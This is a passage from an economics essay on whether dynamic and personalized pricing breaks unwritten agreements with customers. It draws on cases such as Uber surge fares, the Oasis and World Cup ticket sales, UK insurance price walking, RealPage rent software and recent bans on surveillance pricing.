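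Neither company charged anyone a surge price, so neither case shows how many customers one would have driven away. But both companies decided after hearing the reaction that the idea was not worth pursuing. The condition for keeping a promise suggests why. Raising the price of a drink on a hot afternoon would bring in only a few extra cents per sale, and it could drive away people who buy drinks all year and can easily find a Pepsi.

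### Uber's surge fares

Uber kept its policy of charging more when too few drivers were nearby, despite opposition. It multiplied its standard fare, and riders had to accept the multiplier before the app would send their request. Riders based their idea of a normal fare on taxis, which don't charge more at rush hour (Fortune, 2015).

Critics called this price gouging. According to a draft of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020), Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore banned or capped surge pricing, and DiDi, the largest ride-hailing company in China, dropped it and had riders queue instead. Uber kept it, but in 2014 agreed with New York's attorney general to limit surge fares during emergencies, which are the cases most like the snowstorm.

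Despite the complaints, Uber does not seem to have lost many rides. In Castillo's data from Houston, a 10 percent increase in expected fares reduced riders' use of the app by less than 10 percent, even in the long run. But Uber had no ride-hailing competitor in Houston at the time, so unhappy riders had few alternatives.

Uber defended surge pricing by arguing that it gets people home. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko compared two nights in New York in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*. On one of them, in March 2015, four times as many people as usual opened the app near Madison Square Garden after a sold-out Ariana Grande concert. Fares rose to as much as 1.8 times the standard rate, and the number of drivers in the area increased by up to 100%. Uber completed as large a share of requests as before, and riders waited 2.6 minutes on average.

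On New Year's Eve a few months earlier, a fault had switched off surge pricing across the city for 26 minutes, starting at 1:24 a.m. Fares fell from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate. According to Hall and colleagues' summary on Uber's website, waits reached 8 minutes and a quarter of requests went unfulfilled. According to the paper itself, most riders got no car. Both could be true if many people saw no car nearby and never made a request.

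The outage is useful evidence because it happened by accident on a night when demand was high anyway. The concert is weaker evidence. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have come because they knew when the show would end, not because fares had gone up. Two of the three authors worked for Uber.

In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) used almost 50 million observations from Uber to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Uber rounded its price multiplier, so a rider saw 1.2 if the algorithm calculated 1.249 and 1.3 if it calculated 1.251. Conditions were nearly identical in the two cases, so any difference in how many people requested a ride came from the price. From many such comparisons, they estimated a surplus of about $1.60 for each dollar that riders spent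 on UberX, Uber's main service, or $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015.

That figure measures the value of having UberX at all, not whether riders do better with surge pricing than with a steady fare. In the published version of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) built a model of the market from Uber's data and simulated both systems. In the simulations, surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15 percent of gross revenue compared with a steady fare. By the same measure, riders gained 3.57 percent, while drivers lost 0.98 percent and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50 percent. The riders' gain would be about 43 cents on a $12 ride. Riders at all income levels benefited.

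In an earlier draft, Castillo explains why riders could gain from surge pricing even though so many of them disliked it. They wait less, and their time is valuable because they are often on their way to a flight or an appointment. Scarce cars go to the people who need them most. Average fares are also lower, because Uber can charge less when demand is ordinary. A fixed fare would have to be fairly high all week to keep enough drivers free to serve people well on busy nights.

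The last of these gains depends on what Uber would do without surge pricing. The draft assumes that Uber would choose the steady fare that is best for riders, since its actual fares in Houston were about that high and well below what would have maximized its short-run profit. Castillo suggests that Uber was giving up current profit to keep riders coming back, as Okun's patient seller does. The data cover about three weeks in 2017. If Uber later cared less about keeping its riders, it could raise the average fare and take back much of what they had gained from surge pricing.

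### How a price can help people and still seem like a breach

Suppose six people want a ride home from a concert, and the most they would pay is $80, $60, $50, $40, $30 and $25. Three cars are nearby, and the usual fare is $20. At that fare all six want a car, so the three cars go to riders at random. The table compares the average result at the usual fare with the results at two surge fares. In the first surge case, no more cars can come. In the second, the higher fare brings two more drivers, each of whom gives up $25 worth of time and fuel.

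| | Usual fare, 3 cars | Surge fare, 3 cars | Surge fare, 5 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $20 | $45 | $28 |
| Value of the rides to riders | $142.50 | $190 | $260 |
| Total fares | $60 | $135 | $140 |
| Riders' gain | $82.50 | $55 | $120 |
| Total gain, after the extra drivers' costs | $142.50 | $190 | $210 |

With three cars, the surge fare increases the total gain by $47.50 because the rides go to the people who value them most. But riders as a group lose $27.50, while Uber and its drivers collect $75 more. An economist who counts everyone's gains equally would approve of the surge fare, but it is unfair under dual entitlement.

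With five cars, both the total and the riders' share go up. People who dislike surge fares are then partly reacting to what they can see. A rider notices the extra $8 but not the evenings when a steady fare would have left her without a ride. She compares the fare with last week's rather than comparing one system of fares with another, as Castillo does.

Still, her complaint may be reasonable. The gains are averages, and someone who takes an Uber only on New Year's Eve pays the high fare but never benefits from lower fares on ordinary days. A rider may also have gone out only because she expected to get home for $20, and adding up gains and losses gives no special weight to her reliance on that price.

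Whether a surge fare breaches an unwritten agreement depends on whether riders were relying on the usual price. Uber had never promised a steady fare, and it showed riders the higher one before they committed to a ride. A rider's first surge fare may have contradicted what she had learned to expect from taxis, but by her tenth she could hardly claim to have counted on the usual price.

Many of the cases that anger people most resemble the column with three cars. The hardware store can't get more shovels on the morning after a storm, and a concert promoter can't add seats to a full stadium.

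### Oasis and the queue

In August 2024 the British band Oasis put tickets on sale for its first concerts in 16 years. Ten million people joined the online queues, according to Music Week's *Competition and Markets Authority secures commitments on fair treatment of fans*. *Ticketmaster forced to change how it advertises tickets after Oasis row* reports that tickets were initially advertised at £148.50, but that some fans queued for hours and then had only minutes to decide whether to pay more than £350. Many fans blamed an algorithm for the higher prices.

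Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, investigated the ticket seller, Ticketmaster, and said in March 2025 that it had found no evidence that an algorithm had adjusted prices in real time. Ticketmaster had sold standing tickets at two prices, releasing the expensive ones after the cheap ones ran out, without telling people in the queue that it would do so. It had also sold some seats as "platinum" for nearly 2.5 times the standard price, although they had no extra benefits and were often in the same part of the stadium as standard seats. Music Week reports that the tour's organisers had set the higher prices in advance to undercut unofficial resellers.

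The best-known recent scandal over dynamic pricing did not involve dynamic pricing as economists use the term. A clerk selling tickets from two rolls at different prices could have done the same. Fans had queued for hours because they relied on the advertised price. Refusing to pay more would have meant wasting those hours, which made it harder to refuse. A worker who has spent years learning one company's methods is in a similar position when a new owner cuts her pay.

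In September 2025 Ticketmaster gave the CMA formal commitments, which Cardell (2025), the regulator's chief executive, described in a letter to Parliament. Ticketmaster must give fans 24 hours' notice if tickets of the same type will go on sale at several prices. It must also show the range of prices when people join the queue, tell them quickly when the cheaper tickets are gone, and stop using misleading labels. Ticketmaster and the organizers can still charge whatever they like, but the commitments are meant to keep people from relying on the wrong price.

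Ticketmaster welcomed what it called confirmation that "we did not breach consumer law" (TicketNews, 2025). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) points out that the CMA made no finding on whether Ticketmaster had breached the law. Oasis announced that it would not use dynamic pricing for its North American shows.

The British and Irish concerts sold out on the first day anyway, according to Music Business Worldwide. Perhaps ten people wanted each ticket, so the organizers could have offended most of them and still filled every stadium.

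### The 2026 World Cup

FIFA, the governing body of world football, let ticket prices for the 2026 World Cup move with demand. Fans had reason to expect otherwise, because the American, Canadian and Mexican bid in 2018 had described group-stage seats for as little as $21. Kapoor (2026) argues in *FIFA Has Made World Cup Tickets a Financial Instrument* that FIFA turned supporters into a source of revenue and left them with the risk. FIFA also ran its own resale site, where it charged a 15 percent fee and collected from both buyer and seller.

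After a worldwide backlash, FIFA cut the price of some World Cup tickets for teams' most loyal fans, including a few seats at the final for $60 (CBS News, *FIFA slashes price of some World Cup tickets*), but most buyers did not get a discount.

Some people refused to pay the prices for the 2026 World Cup. NPR's *With just days left, the U.S. opening match at the World Cup* (2026) reported that FIFA still had 132 tickets left for the United States' opening match four days before it was played. Regular seats cost from $1,120 to $2,735. Thousands more tickets were on resale sites, and FIFA's own resale site had tickets for the American and Canadian openers for as little as $690. FIFA's president had claimed in February that every match was sold out. The Irish Times' *Will fans finally say ‘no’ at World Cup 2026?* (2026) reported that almost 200,000 group-stage tickets were still available on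 the day the tournament began.

Even so, 澎湃新闻's *世界杯经济账* (2026), a Chinese account of the tournament's finances, puts attendance at more than 6.8 million, with 99.6 percent of seats taken. It estimates that tickets and hospitality brought in about $3 billion, compared with about $930 million in Qatar in 2022. Much of that increase came from the tournament's growth from 64 matches to 104. Qatar sold about 3.2 million tickets, so attendance about doubled and revenue per spectator rose by roughly half. Singh (2026), in *The 2026 World Cup had its flaws, yes*, judged the event a success for FIFA on most measures.

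FIFA kept its sales figures secret throughout, so outsiders can't tell how many seats filled only because prices fell at the end. Late price cuts can also cause resentment. A fan who paid $1,120 and then saw tickets for $690 is in the same position as the customers in Anderson and Simester's experiment.

But football fans have few ways to punish FIFA. No rival holds another World Cup. The next men's tournament is four years away, and at the oil dealer's discount factor of 0.9 a year, a dollar lost then is worth only 66 cents now. The relationship value is small even if fans are very angry, and the temptation in this case was hundreds of millions of dollars.

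### The supermarket shelf

Many people expect surge pricing to reach supermarkets next, even though most shoppers return every week and can choose another store. They expect it because of electronic shelf labels, small screens that replace paper price tags. The Associated Press reports that Walmart used to need two days to change the prices on the 120,000 items in a typical store, and now needs a few minutes with the screens. In 2024, two US senators wrote to the grocery chain Kroger to ask whether it would use the labels for dynamic pricing. Kroger denied raising prices at times of peak demand.

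Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Evan Sanders and Robert Bray tested the fear that electronic shelf labels would bring surge pricing to supermarkets. They used prices from 2019 to 2024 at one unnamed American chain. UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025) reports that the data contain more than 180 million observations from 114 stores in four states. The stores installed the labels gradually between October 2022 and mid-2024. The researchers looked for short-lived price increases with no other explanation.

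Before the labels, such increases affected 0.005 percent of products on any given day. Afterwards the share rose by 0.0006 percentage points. In a store with 100,000 products, that would be an increase from 5 products a day to 5.6. Discounts became slightly more common. When prices changed, they usually changed across the whole chain rather than in a single busy store.

This is good evidence that making prices cheaper to change does not by itself produce surges, which is also what the national surveys of firms had suggested. In *Digital Shelf Labels*, Stamatopoulos gives two reasons for the grocers' restraint. Grocers set prices to keep customers returning rather than to earn the most from one trip, and they find it very hard to measure how shoppers respond to a price. The first reason is another example of relationship value, while the second could weaken as pricing software improves.

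The study covers only one chain, in a period when politicians were watching the industry closely. A chain that used the labels to raise all its prices a little, or to keep them high for months, would not show up as surging. The labels are also less common in the United States, where 5 to 10 percent of supermarkets had them by 2025, compared with about 80 percent in Europe. European stores have often used them for markdowns. The Dutch chain Albert Heijn, for example, has tested a system that lowers prices every 15 minutes on food close to its expiry date. But Norwegian grocers with electronic labels change prices several times a day to keep up with competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Worry Electronic Shelf Labels Will Facilitate Dynamic Pricing*. Such prices can change as often as prices that follow demand, and shoppers may not be able to tell the difference.

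The economist Alberto Cavallo found a similar pattern in *More Amazon Effects* (2018), a study of large American retail chains that sell both online and in stores. Regular prices lasted 6.7 months on average in 2008–2010 but only about 3.7 months in 2014–2017, and they changed more often for products that Amazon also sold. Chains also became more likely to charge the same price everywhere, presumably because anyone with a phone can see a local difference. Prices also responded more to fuel costs and exchange rates.

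Online competition therefore made prices somewhat more flexible. But Cavallo mostly traced how prices responded to changes in costs, and customers tolerate price changes of that kind. A uniform national price also can't follow demand at a single store on a hot Saturday. Retailers still kept to the understanding that they won't exploit a surge in demand.

### How airlines and hotels got away with it

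Airlines and hotels change their prices constantly, and most travelers put up with it. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders says people accept fluctuating prices for seats on a plane and cars on the road because these are limited, whereas goods in stores are plentiful. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, since people objected to higher prices for shovels after a snowstorm and for Oasis tickets, which were also limited.

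Presentation probably helped customers accept variable airfares. In 1977 American Airlines introduced Super Saver fares, which cut the price for people who booked well in advance. The old fare remained the reference transaction, and vacationers saw the new system as a way to pay less. In the Canadian survey, people similarly objected less to a car dealer who ended a discount than to one who added a surcharge. Travelers could also lower their fare by booking earlier or flying on a Tuesday, while the shovel buyers could not choose when they needed a shovel.

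Hotels are the more revealing case because Okun himself used them as an example of steady prices. His innkeeper held back from raising rates because guests did not compare every hotel before each visit. Travel websites have since made that comparison almost effortless. A hotel whose guests compare prices every time loses little loyalty by charging more during a convention, and those guests no longer rely on last month's rate.

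On this account, travelers mostly stopped expecting steady fares rather than coming to see changing fares as fair. The implicit contract ended, so airlines could no longer breach it by changing prices. Travelers now have to check prices before every trip, and airlines have less reason to limit price increases. Airlines partly replaced the loyalty that rested on this unwritten agreement with programs that had published terms. American launched its frequent-flyer program in 1981, and collecting miles gives passengers a reason to return that doesn't depend on steady fares.

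### Whether outrage lasts

People who are used to changing prices in one market have not come to accept them in others. By 2024 Americans had lived with surge fares for over a decade and with fluctuating airfares for much longer, yet Wendy's met about the same reaction as Coca-Cola had in 1999. People also still fear surge pricing in supermarkets, despite the finding that it hardly happens. In a 2026 poll for a union that represents grocery workers, reported in Gadget Review's *Majority Of Americans Want Surveillance Pricing Banned*, 67 percent of Americans favored banning digital price tags from grocery stores. The union has an interest in the result, since the tags replace work that its members do.

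Anger at a particular seller appears to matter less. Uber's riders kept using the service, and Oasis and FIFA filled their stadiums. All three sold something that people badly wanted and could not easily get elsewhere, so these cases are weak evidence about sellers with close competitors. Coca-Cola and Wendy's did have close competitors, but both retreated before it was clear whether angry customers would leave.

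The volume of complaints also doesn't predict how much business a firm will lose. Oasis fans complained to regulators but still bought every ticket. The retailer in Anderson and Simester's experiment lost many customers after marking down some of its products, a change too ordinary to make the news.

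## Do pricing systems charge loyal or captive customers more?

Okun's innkeeper kept his rate steady so that his guest would keep coming back without comparing rates. For years, British home and car insurers instead sold the first year's policy cheaply, sometimes below cost, and then raised the premium at each renewal for customers who seemed unlikely to leave. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, calls this price walking. It is harder to notice than a surge fare because an insurance premium already depends on who is buying it, and a customer can't see what a newcomer with an identical house would pay.

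### How insurers picked out loyal customers

According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), insurers set premiums by adding a margin to their expected claims and expenses. Only one firm in the FCA's sample added the same margin for everyone. Most of the others used statistical models to estimate how high a price each customer would accept. A conversion model predicted whether a new customer would buy at a given price, and a retention model predicted whether an existing customer would renew. A lifetime value model then added up the expected profit from renewals and extras.

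Firms' pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 facts about a customer. Some, such as her age, affect the risk of a claim. Others probably don't, such as where she shops, which web browser she uses and what time of day she bought the policy. Firms also kept testing small price changes to see who would leave.

Suppose two customers each cost an insurer £200 a year, and the insurer can charge each of them £220 or £250 to renew. One compares prices every year and the other rarely does.

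| | Chance of renewing at £220 | Chance of renewing at £250 | Expected profit at £220 | Expected profit at £250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares prices | 80% | 30% | £16 | £15 |
| Rarely looks | 95% | 90% | £19 | £45 |

A program that maximizes this year's profit would charge the first customer £220 and the second £250. Maximizing profit over several years would not help the second customer, since she is likely to renew next year too.

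This only seems to contradict the theory that a firm treats its longest-standing customers best. If a customer will keep paying whatever the insurer does, the relationship value is close to zero, even if she stays for 20 years. The insurer would be less likely to overcharge her if it knew she compared prices.

Insurers could practise price walking without clever software. They knew little about people who held old policies that were no longer on sale, so some raised all of these customers' premiums by the same amount each year. The retention models let firms aim the increases at the people least likely to react.

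### Was it a breach?

The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would together have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk. The next table compares average prices for a typical risk, using FCA figures published by the law firm Pinsent Masons and in LBC's *How big are the loyalty penalties*.

| Policy | New customer | Customer of more than five years | Difference |
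|---|---|---|---|
| Car | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |

Some people who had been with their insurer for less than four years also paid high prices, so length of stay did not fully explain who paid more. In the FCA's consumer research, one in three people who paid high prices showed some sign of vulnerability, such as having little money to fall back on.

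No insurer had promised to treat existing and new customers alike. Renewal letters also had to show last year's premium, so customers who read them could see the increase. Part of the increase only recovered the loss on a discounted first year, much as a shop raises its prices again after a sale.

Other evidence suggests a breach. Many firms kept raising the margin after recovering the introductory discount. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* found that many of the customers who paid for this believed their insurer was offering them a competitive price. Some renewal letters gave reasons for an increase, such as higher costs or taxes, but none that the FCA reviewed mentioned that an introductory offer had ended or that customers might get a lower price by phoning. When interviewers explained price walking, even people who shopped around and gained from it thought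 it was wrong, and one of them said, "it makes me feel cheated."

The later increases therefore fit the definition of a breach better than the first. Customers relied on their insurer to keep the price reasonable, and the insurer used that reliance to choose whom to charge more.

Insurers used some of the extra money from loyal customers to compete for new ones with cheap first-year policies. The industry spent about £2.3 billion a year on attracting new business.

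### What happened after the ban

Since January 1, 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote a customer renewing a home or car policy more than they would charge her as a new customer. The rule doesn't limit what they charge new customers. The FCA predicted that it would save customers £4.2 billion over ten years.

Three years later, a study by its economists, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), compared millions of policies from before and after the ban.

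| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Car, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Car, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

The gap between what existing and new customers paid for home insurance fell from £95 to £49, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers still benefited somewhat, because their premiums stayed flat while the expected cost of claims per policy rose by 49 percent.

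In car insurance, the price gap between new and long-standing customers grew after the ban, which Chan and colleagues count as a success. Drivers who stay with an insurer are on average much less likely to cost it money, so they should pay less than new customers, but before the ban they paid nearly the same. Margins are a better guide than prices here because they account for risk. The insurer's expected margin rose with each year a customer stayed, but much less after the ban than before it.

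Inflation makes it hard to tell whether the ban lowered prices overall. Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies that insurers had price-walked with groups they had not, since inflation should have affected both. They found that the ban cut the average car premium by £6.63, or a little over 1 percent. That would save drivers about £1.6 billion over ten years, though the figure could be anywhere from £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted savings of £2.5 billion. Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the average price of home insurance.

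It is also unclear who gained, because the data describe policies rather than policyholders. The winners may include elderly customers who had never switched and rich customers who hadn't bothered to. The losers may include poor families who had looked for a cheap first-year deal every year.

Since the ban, customers have told the consumer group Which? that they found their own insurer quoting less than their renewal price. According to *Insurance premiums rise in spite of loyalty penalty ban*, this may be because the ban still lets insurers charge different prices on their own websites and on comparison sites. The FCA's supervisors found firms breaking the rule, but mostly through technical errors, such as a system failing to record a change in a customer's details. Some of the remaining difference may not be a penalty for loyalty, because people who chose an insurer for reasons other than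 price tend to stay longer and may have paid a higher margin from the start.

### Tenants and RealPage

A tenant whose lease is ending is captive in a different way. If moving would cost her $2,400, she saves money by renewing for a year at any increase under $200 a month, even if an identical apartment next door is available at her old rent. A landlord who knows this could charge her more than a newcomer.

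Many American landlords did not fully use that advantage. In an NPR interview broadcast by WKAR (2022), the interviewer observed that renters knew they could sometimes ask for a smaller rent increase and get it. Her guest, the reporter Heather Vogell, had investigated RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Vogell said RealPage discouraged landlords from bargaining with renters. One of the software's developers had told her that leasing agents, who deal with tenants in person, had too much empathy.

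Inman's *RealPage software may have pushed US rents sky high, new report says* (2022) identifies the software's developer as Jeffrey Roper, a former airline executive, and quotes him as saying "there's way too much empathy going on here." He was describing the discretion a clerk uses when she waives a fee for a regular. Landlords could reject the software's recommendations, but former employees told ProPublica, which published Vogell's investigation, that landlords accepted as many as 90 percent of them.

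In the lawsuits against RealPage, renters, states and the US Justice Department alleged that landlords were in effect fixing prices together, because the company's software drew on private data about their competitors' rents. That claim concerns dealings among landlords, not whether they exploit tenants' moving costs. A landlord could do that without knowing anything about his competitors, and landlords could collude over empty apartments without changing how they treat existing tenants.

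The best evidence on the collusion claim comes from Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026). They worked out which management companies had adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019 and matched them to rents and occupancy in apartment buildings across 50 American cities.

If the software helped landlords follow the market, its users should have cut rents faster than other landlords in a recession and filled more apartments. Colluding landlords would have had no reason to do that. In the recession of 2008–2010, buildings using the software did charge less and have fewer vacancies than similar buildings nearby. Either better forecasting or collusion could explain why they charged more and had more vacancies in the recovery of 2014–2016.

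Calder-Wang and Kim also found that in neighborhoods where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and left more apartments empty. Better forecasting alone would not produce that combination, but higher costs in those neighborhoods might. So they built a model of renters' choices in ten cities and calculated what each landlord would charge if he maximized his own profit, and what he would charge if all users of the same program maximized their joint profit. For the period before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, the joint-profit case fit the data better for users of each program. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of the two programs.

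Calder-Wang and Kim estimate in their paper that the higher markup averages $25 a month per apartment and affects 4.2 million apartments. The size is uncertain, since their slides dated six days later gave $53 a month. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), had also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It estimated $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

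None of this proves that anyone agreed to fix prices, and Calder-Wang and Kim say they did not detect an act of coordination. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, writing for PYMNTS, argue that a landlord may have an innocent reason to leave an apartment empty, since renting it today means giving up the chance of a better offer next month. They also argue that coordination gains landlords little when buildings are nearly full, because a full building couldn't take in a competitor's tenants. In a newer project, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues aim to separate collusion from the effect of having better information.

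These studies provide little evidence about whether landlords broke unwritten agreements with tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim's data record asking rents, which landlords advertise to new tenants, so the data can't show whether landlords charged existing tenants more because those tenants had reason to stay, as the landlord in the Canadian survey did. The evidence that RealPage's software led landlords to do this is mainly Roper's remark and ProPublica's reporting. Comparing renewal rents with asking rents in the same buildings would be much more informative.

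Flexible rents can also help tenants by falling in a recession, when many people are losing work.

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. It proposed a settlement with one of them, Greystar, in August 2025 and with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The proposed terms bar its software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents and require RealPage to remove features that limit rent decreases. As of February 2026, lawsuits by state attorneys general and against other software companies were continuing. The settlement deals with coordination, so a landlord can still use his own records to work out which tenants would find it hardest to move.

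### Accusations that are hard to check

Insurers had to show the FCA how they set prices, but most accusations of personalized pricing rest on much less evidence. In July 2025 the president of Delta Air Lines told investors that AI from an Israeli company, Fetcherr, was helping to set 3 percent of its domestic fares, and that Delta aimed for 20 percent by the end of the year. Three US senators, relying mainly on what executives had told investors, wrote to ask whether Delta would use personal data to charge each passenger the most they would pay. Delta replied that it had never used personal data to set individual fares, was not testing this and had no plans to. Its statements to investors and its reply to the senators can both be true, since software can change a fare constantly while showing everyone the same fare at any given moment.

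Other accusations concern people with few alternatives. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that the New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company who alleged that it charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit over app prices that depended on whether the customer was at the store. A San Francisco news outlet found that the same New York hotel rooms cost more when its reporter's browser appeared to be in San Francisco rather than Phoenix, a difference based on city rather than individual customer. The retail analyst Neil Saunders told Marketplace in November 2026 that personalized pricing was spreading but still not very common among mainstream retailers.

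The best-documented American case has not been shown to involve personal data. In 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, recruited 437 volunteers in four cities to test prices on the grocery delivery service Instacart. Within each group, volunteers chose the same items from the same store at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. The highest price for an item was as much as 23 percent above the lowest, and the total for identical baskets varied by about 7 percent. One carton of eggs at a Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.

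Instacart responded that retailers were running ordinary price tests, which assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data. The volunteers' results could not disprove this. In December 2025, within two weeks of the report, Instacart stopped letting retailers run such tests.

A random price test breaks the understanding that neighbors who buy the same eggs from the same store at the same moment will pay the same price, even though it doesn't single out loyal or captive shoppers. Instacart's quick retreat suggests it thought customers cared about this. A firm would also need the results of such a test if it later wanted to charge each customer a different price.

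### An experiment in which most customers could pay less

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra carried out both steps in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to advertise jobs. New business customers first saw prices chosen at random. Dubé and Misra then used a machine-learning model to estimate how much each business would pay, based on what it had said about itself when signing up. Finally, they tested the model's prices on a new set of customers.

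Personalized prices raised expected profit by 19 percent compared with the most profitable single price. More than 60 percent of customers did better because the model set their prices below the single price. But those willing to pay the most lost more than the others gained, so customers as a group were worse off.

Whether personalized pricing helps or hurts a customer depends on the price used for comparison. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99 a month, while the most profitable single price was about $327. A business quoted $250 would pay less than $327 but more than the $99 that earlier customers had paid. If a firm already charges everyone as much as it profitably can, personalization is likely to lower many people's prices. If it has been charging less than that, as Okun's sellers do, it may also learn while personalizing its prices how much more it could charge everyone.

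These customers were also new, so they had no accustomed price and no history with the company. A business willing to pay a lot for job advertisements isn't necessarily captive or loyal. The experiment shows that personalized prices can help many buyers, but firms can also use such prices against the customers who trust them most, as the British insurers did.

Competition can also change the result. In a model by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, customers can be worse off when only some firms can personalize prices than when all or none can. According to the FTC's summary of the limited research, some customers gain while others lose, and customers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. Dubé and Misra's simulations do not fully support the second point, because giving the firm more data sometimes made customers better off and sometimes worse off.

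### What customers "reasonably expect"

The FTC's proposed policy of August 2026 calls for disclosure where customers reasonably expect a common price. It rests on two legal tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects her decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Secrecy matters under both tests because a shopper who doesn't know that a store has personalized its price may be misled and can't avoid the harm by going to another store.

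Several of the FTC's examples involve captive customers. The FTC offers these examples for discussion and doesn't accuse any company of the practices they describe. In one, a ride-hailing company charges a customer more because her phone has no competitor's app on it. In others, a hotel raises its price for a person traveling to a funeral, and a food delivery company charges more to people who can't easily leave home. These examples closely resemble the case of the landlord whom the Canadians condemned.

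Disclosure would help some of these people more than others. The ride-hailing customer could install a second app, but the person in another example, who is on the way to a hospital with a life-threatening condition, has no time to act on a notice. The FTC takes no position for now on whether a fully disclosed personalized price can still be unfair.

A rule based on expectations also protects people only while they have those expectations. If most stores began to personalize prices and posted notices about it, shoppers would stop expecting a common price, as travelers did with airfares. The FTC's treatment of insurance shows the problem. It says that premiums must vary with each person's risk, and it classes insurance among the products whose prices have always been personal. But British insurers charged loyal customers an extra margin that had nothing to do with risk, and this was easier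 to hide because customers expected individual premiums.

Even if finalized, the proposal would not bind the FTC or anyone else, and the agency would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law. In October 2026 the FTC also began collecting evidence by ordering nine companies to answer detailed questions about how they use personal data to charge some customers more and pay some workers less. The orders do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. According to Smalley, the recipients include major airlines, Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target.

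### State and city bans

Some states and cities have gone further than disclosure. The table gives the position in mid-November 2026.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Ban, aimed at grocery stores | Law |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries, which lets shoppers sue | Law |
| Connecticut | Ban | Law |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York State | Ban | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor |
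| New York City | Ban | Passed on November 12, 2026, awaiting the mayor |

New York City's council approved its bill by 44 votes to 5. As EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* explains, the bill covers prices set by an algorithm that uses personal data to charge people different amounts for the same thing. The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote but had not signed the bill as of November 17. New York State's bill had been awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision for months, and its supporters feared she might weaken it before signing it.

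These laws apply to pricing that uses personal data, so they would probably not cover a test like Instacart's if it really was random. They would cover a retailer's version of the insurers' retention models, which use a customer's own history to predict whether she will leave.

### Would a ban end discounts?

Retailers argue that such laws will raise prices, because stores use the same data to offer people deals. The National Retail Federation, an industry group, sued in 2025 to block an earlier New York State law that requires a label on prices set with personal data. It said the label would stigmatize a tool that lowers prices. A federal judge dismissed the suit that October.

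The argument that banning different prices for different customers hurts bargain hunters holds in some markets but not in others. Suppose a café's lunch costs $2 to make. Twelve office workers would pay up to $10 for it, and eight students would pay up to $6. If the café can tell them apart, it charges each group its limit. If a ban forces it to set one price, it earns $96 at $10 and $80 at $6, so it charges $10 and the students go without lunch. Now suppose there are eight office workers and twelve students. The café then earns $64 at $10 and still $80 at $6, so the ban lowers the office workers' price to $6 and the students still pay $6. A ban therefore hurts bargain hunters most where many customers would pay the full price.

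Britain provides a partial test of the industry's argument. New customers lost many of their cheap deals after 2022, as the argument predicts, but the FCA's economists found no sign that the ban raised average prices, and in car insurance they fell slightly. British insurers compete strongly for customers, and most people buy car insurance through comparison sites. Insurance Business' *Banning loyalty penalties in insurance could backfire, expert warns* describes a theoretical study in which Fu and his colleagues conclude that requiring equal prices could push prices up where competition is weak.

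New York City's bill tries to avoid the problem by allowing genuine and transparent discounts, including loyalty programs and lower prices for students and veterans. But whether a price difference is a discount or a surcharge depends partly on how it is presented. A store could raise its shelf price by 10 percent and then use personal data to send a coupon to everyone except the customers who would buy anyway. Those customers would pay more than before, for the same reason that loyal policyholders did. They may not object much, judging by the mild reaction to the Canadian car dealer who ended a discount.

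## Does scheduling software break an understanding with workers?

Shops and restaurants cut staff hours in slow weeks long before they had scheduling software. But the software can redo the schedule every time the forecast changes, which is more often than a manager could by hand.

### From a sales forecast to a shift

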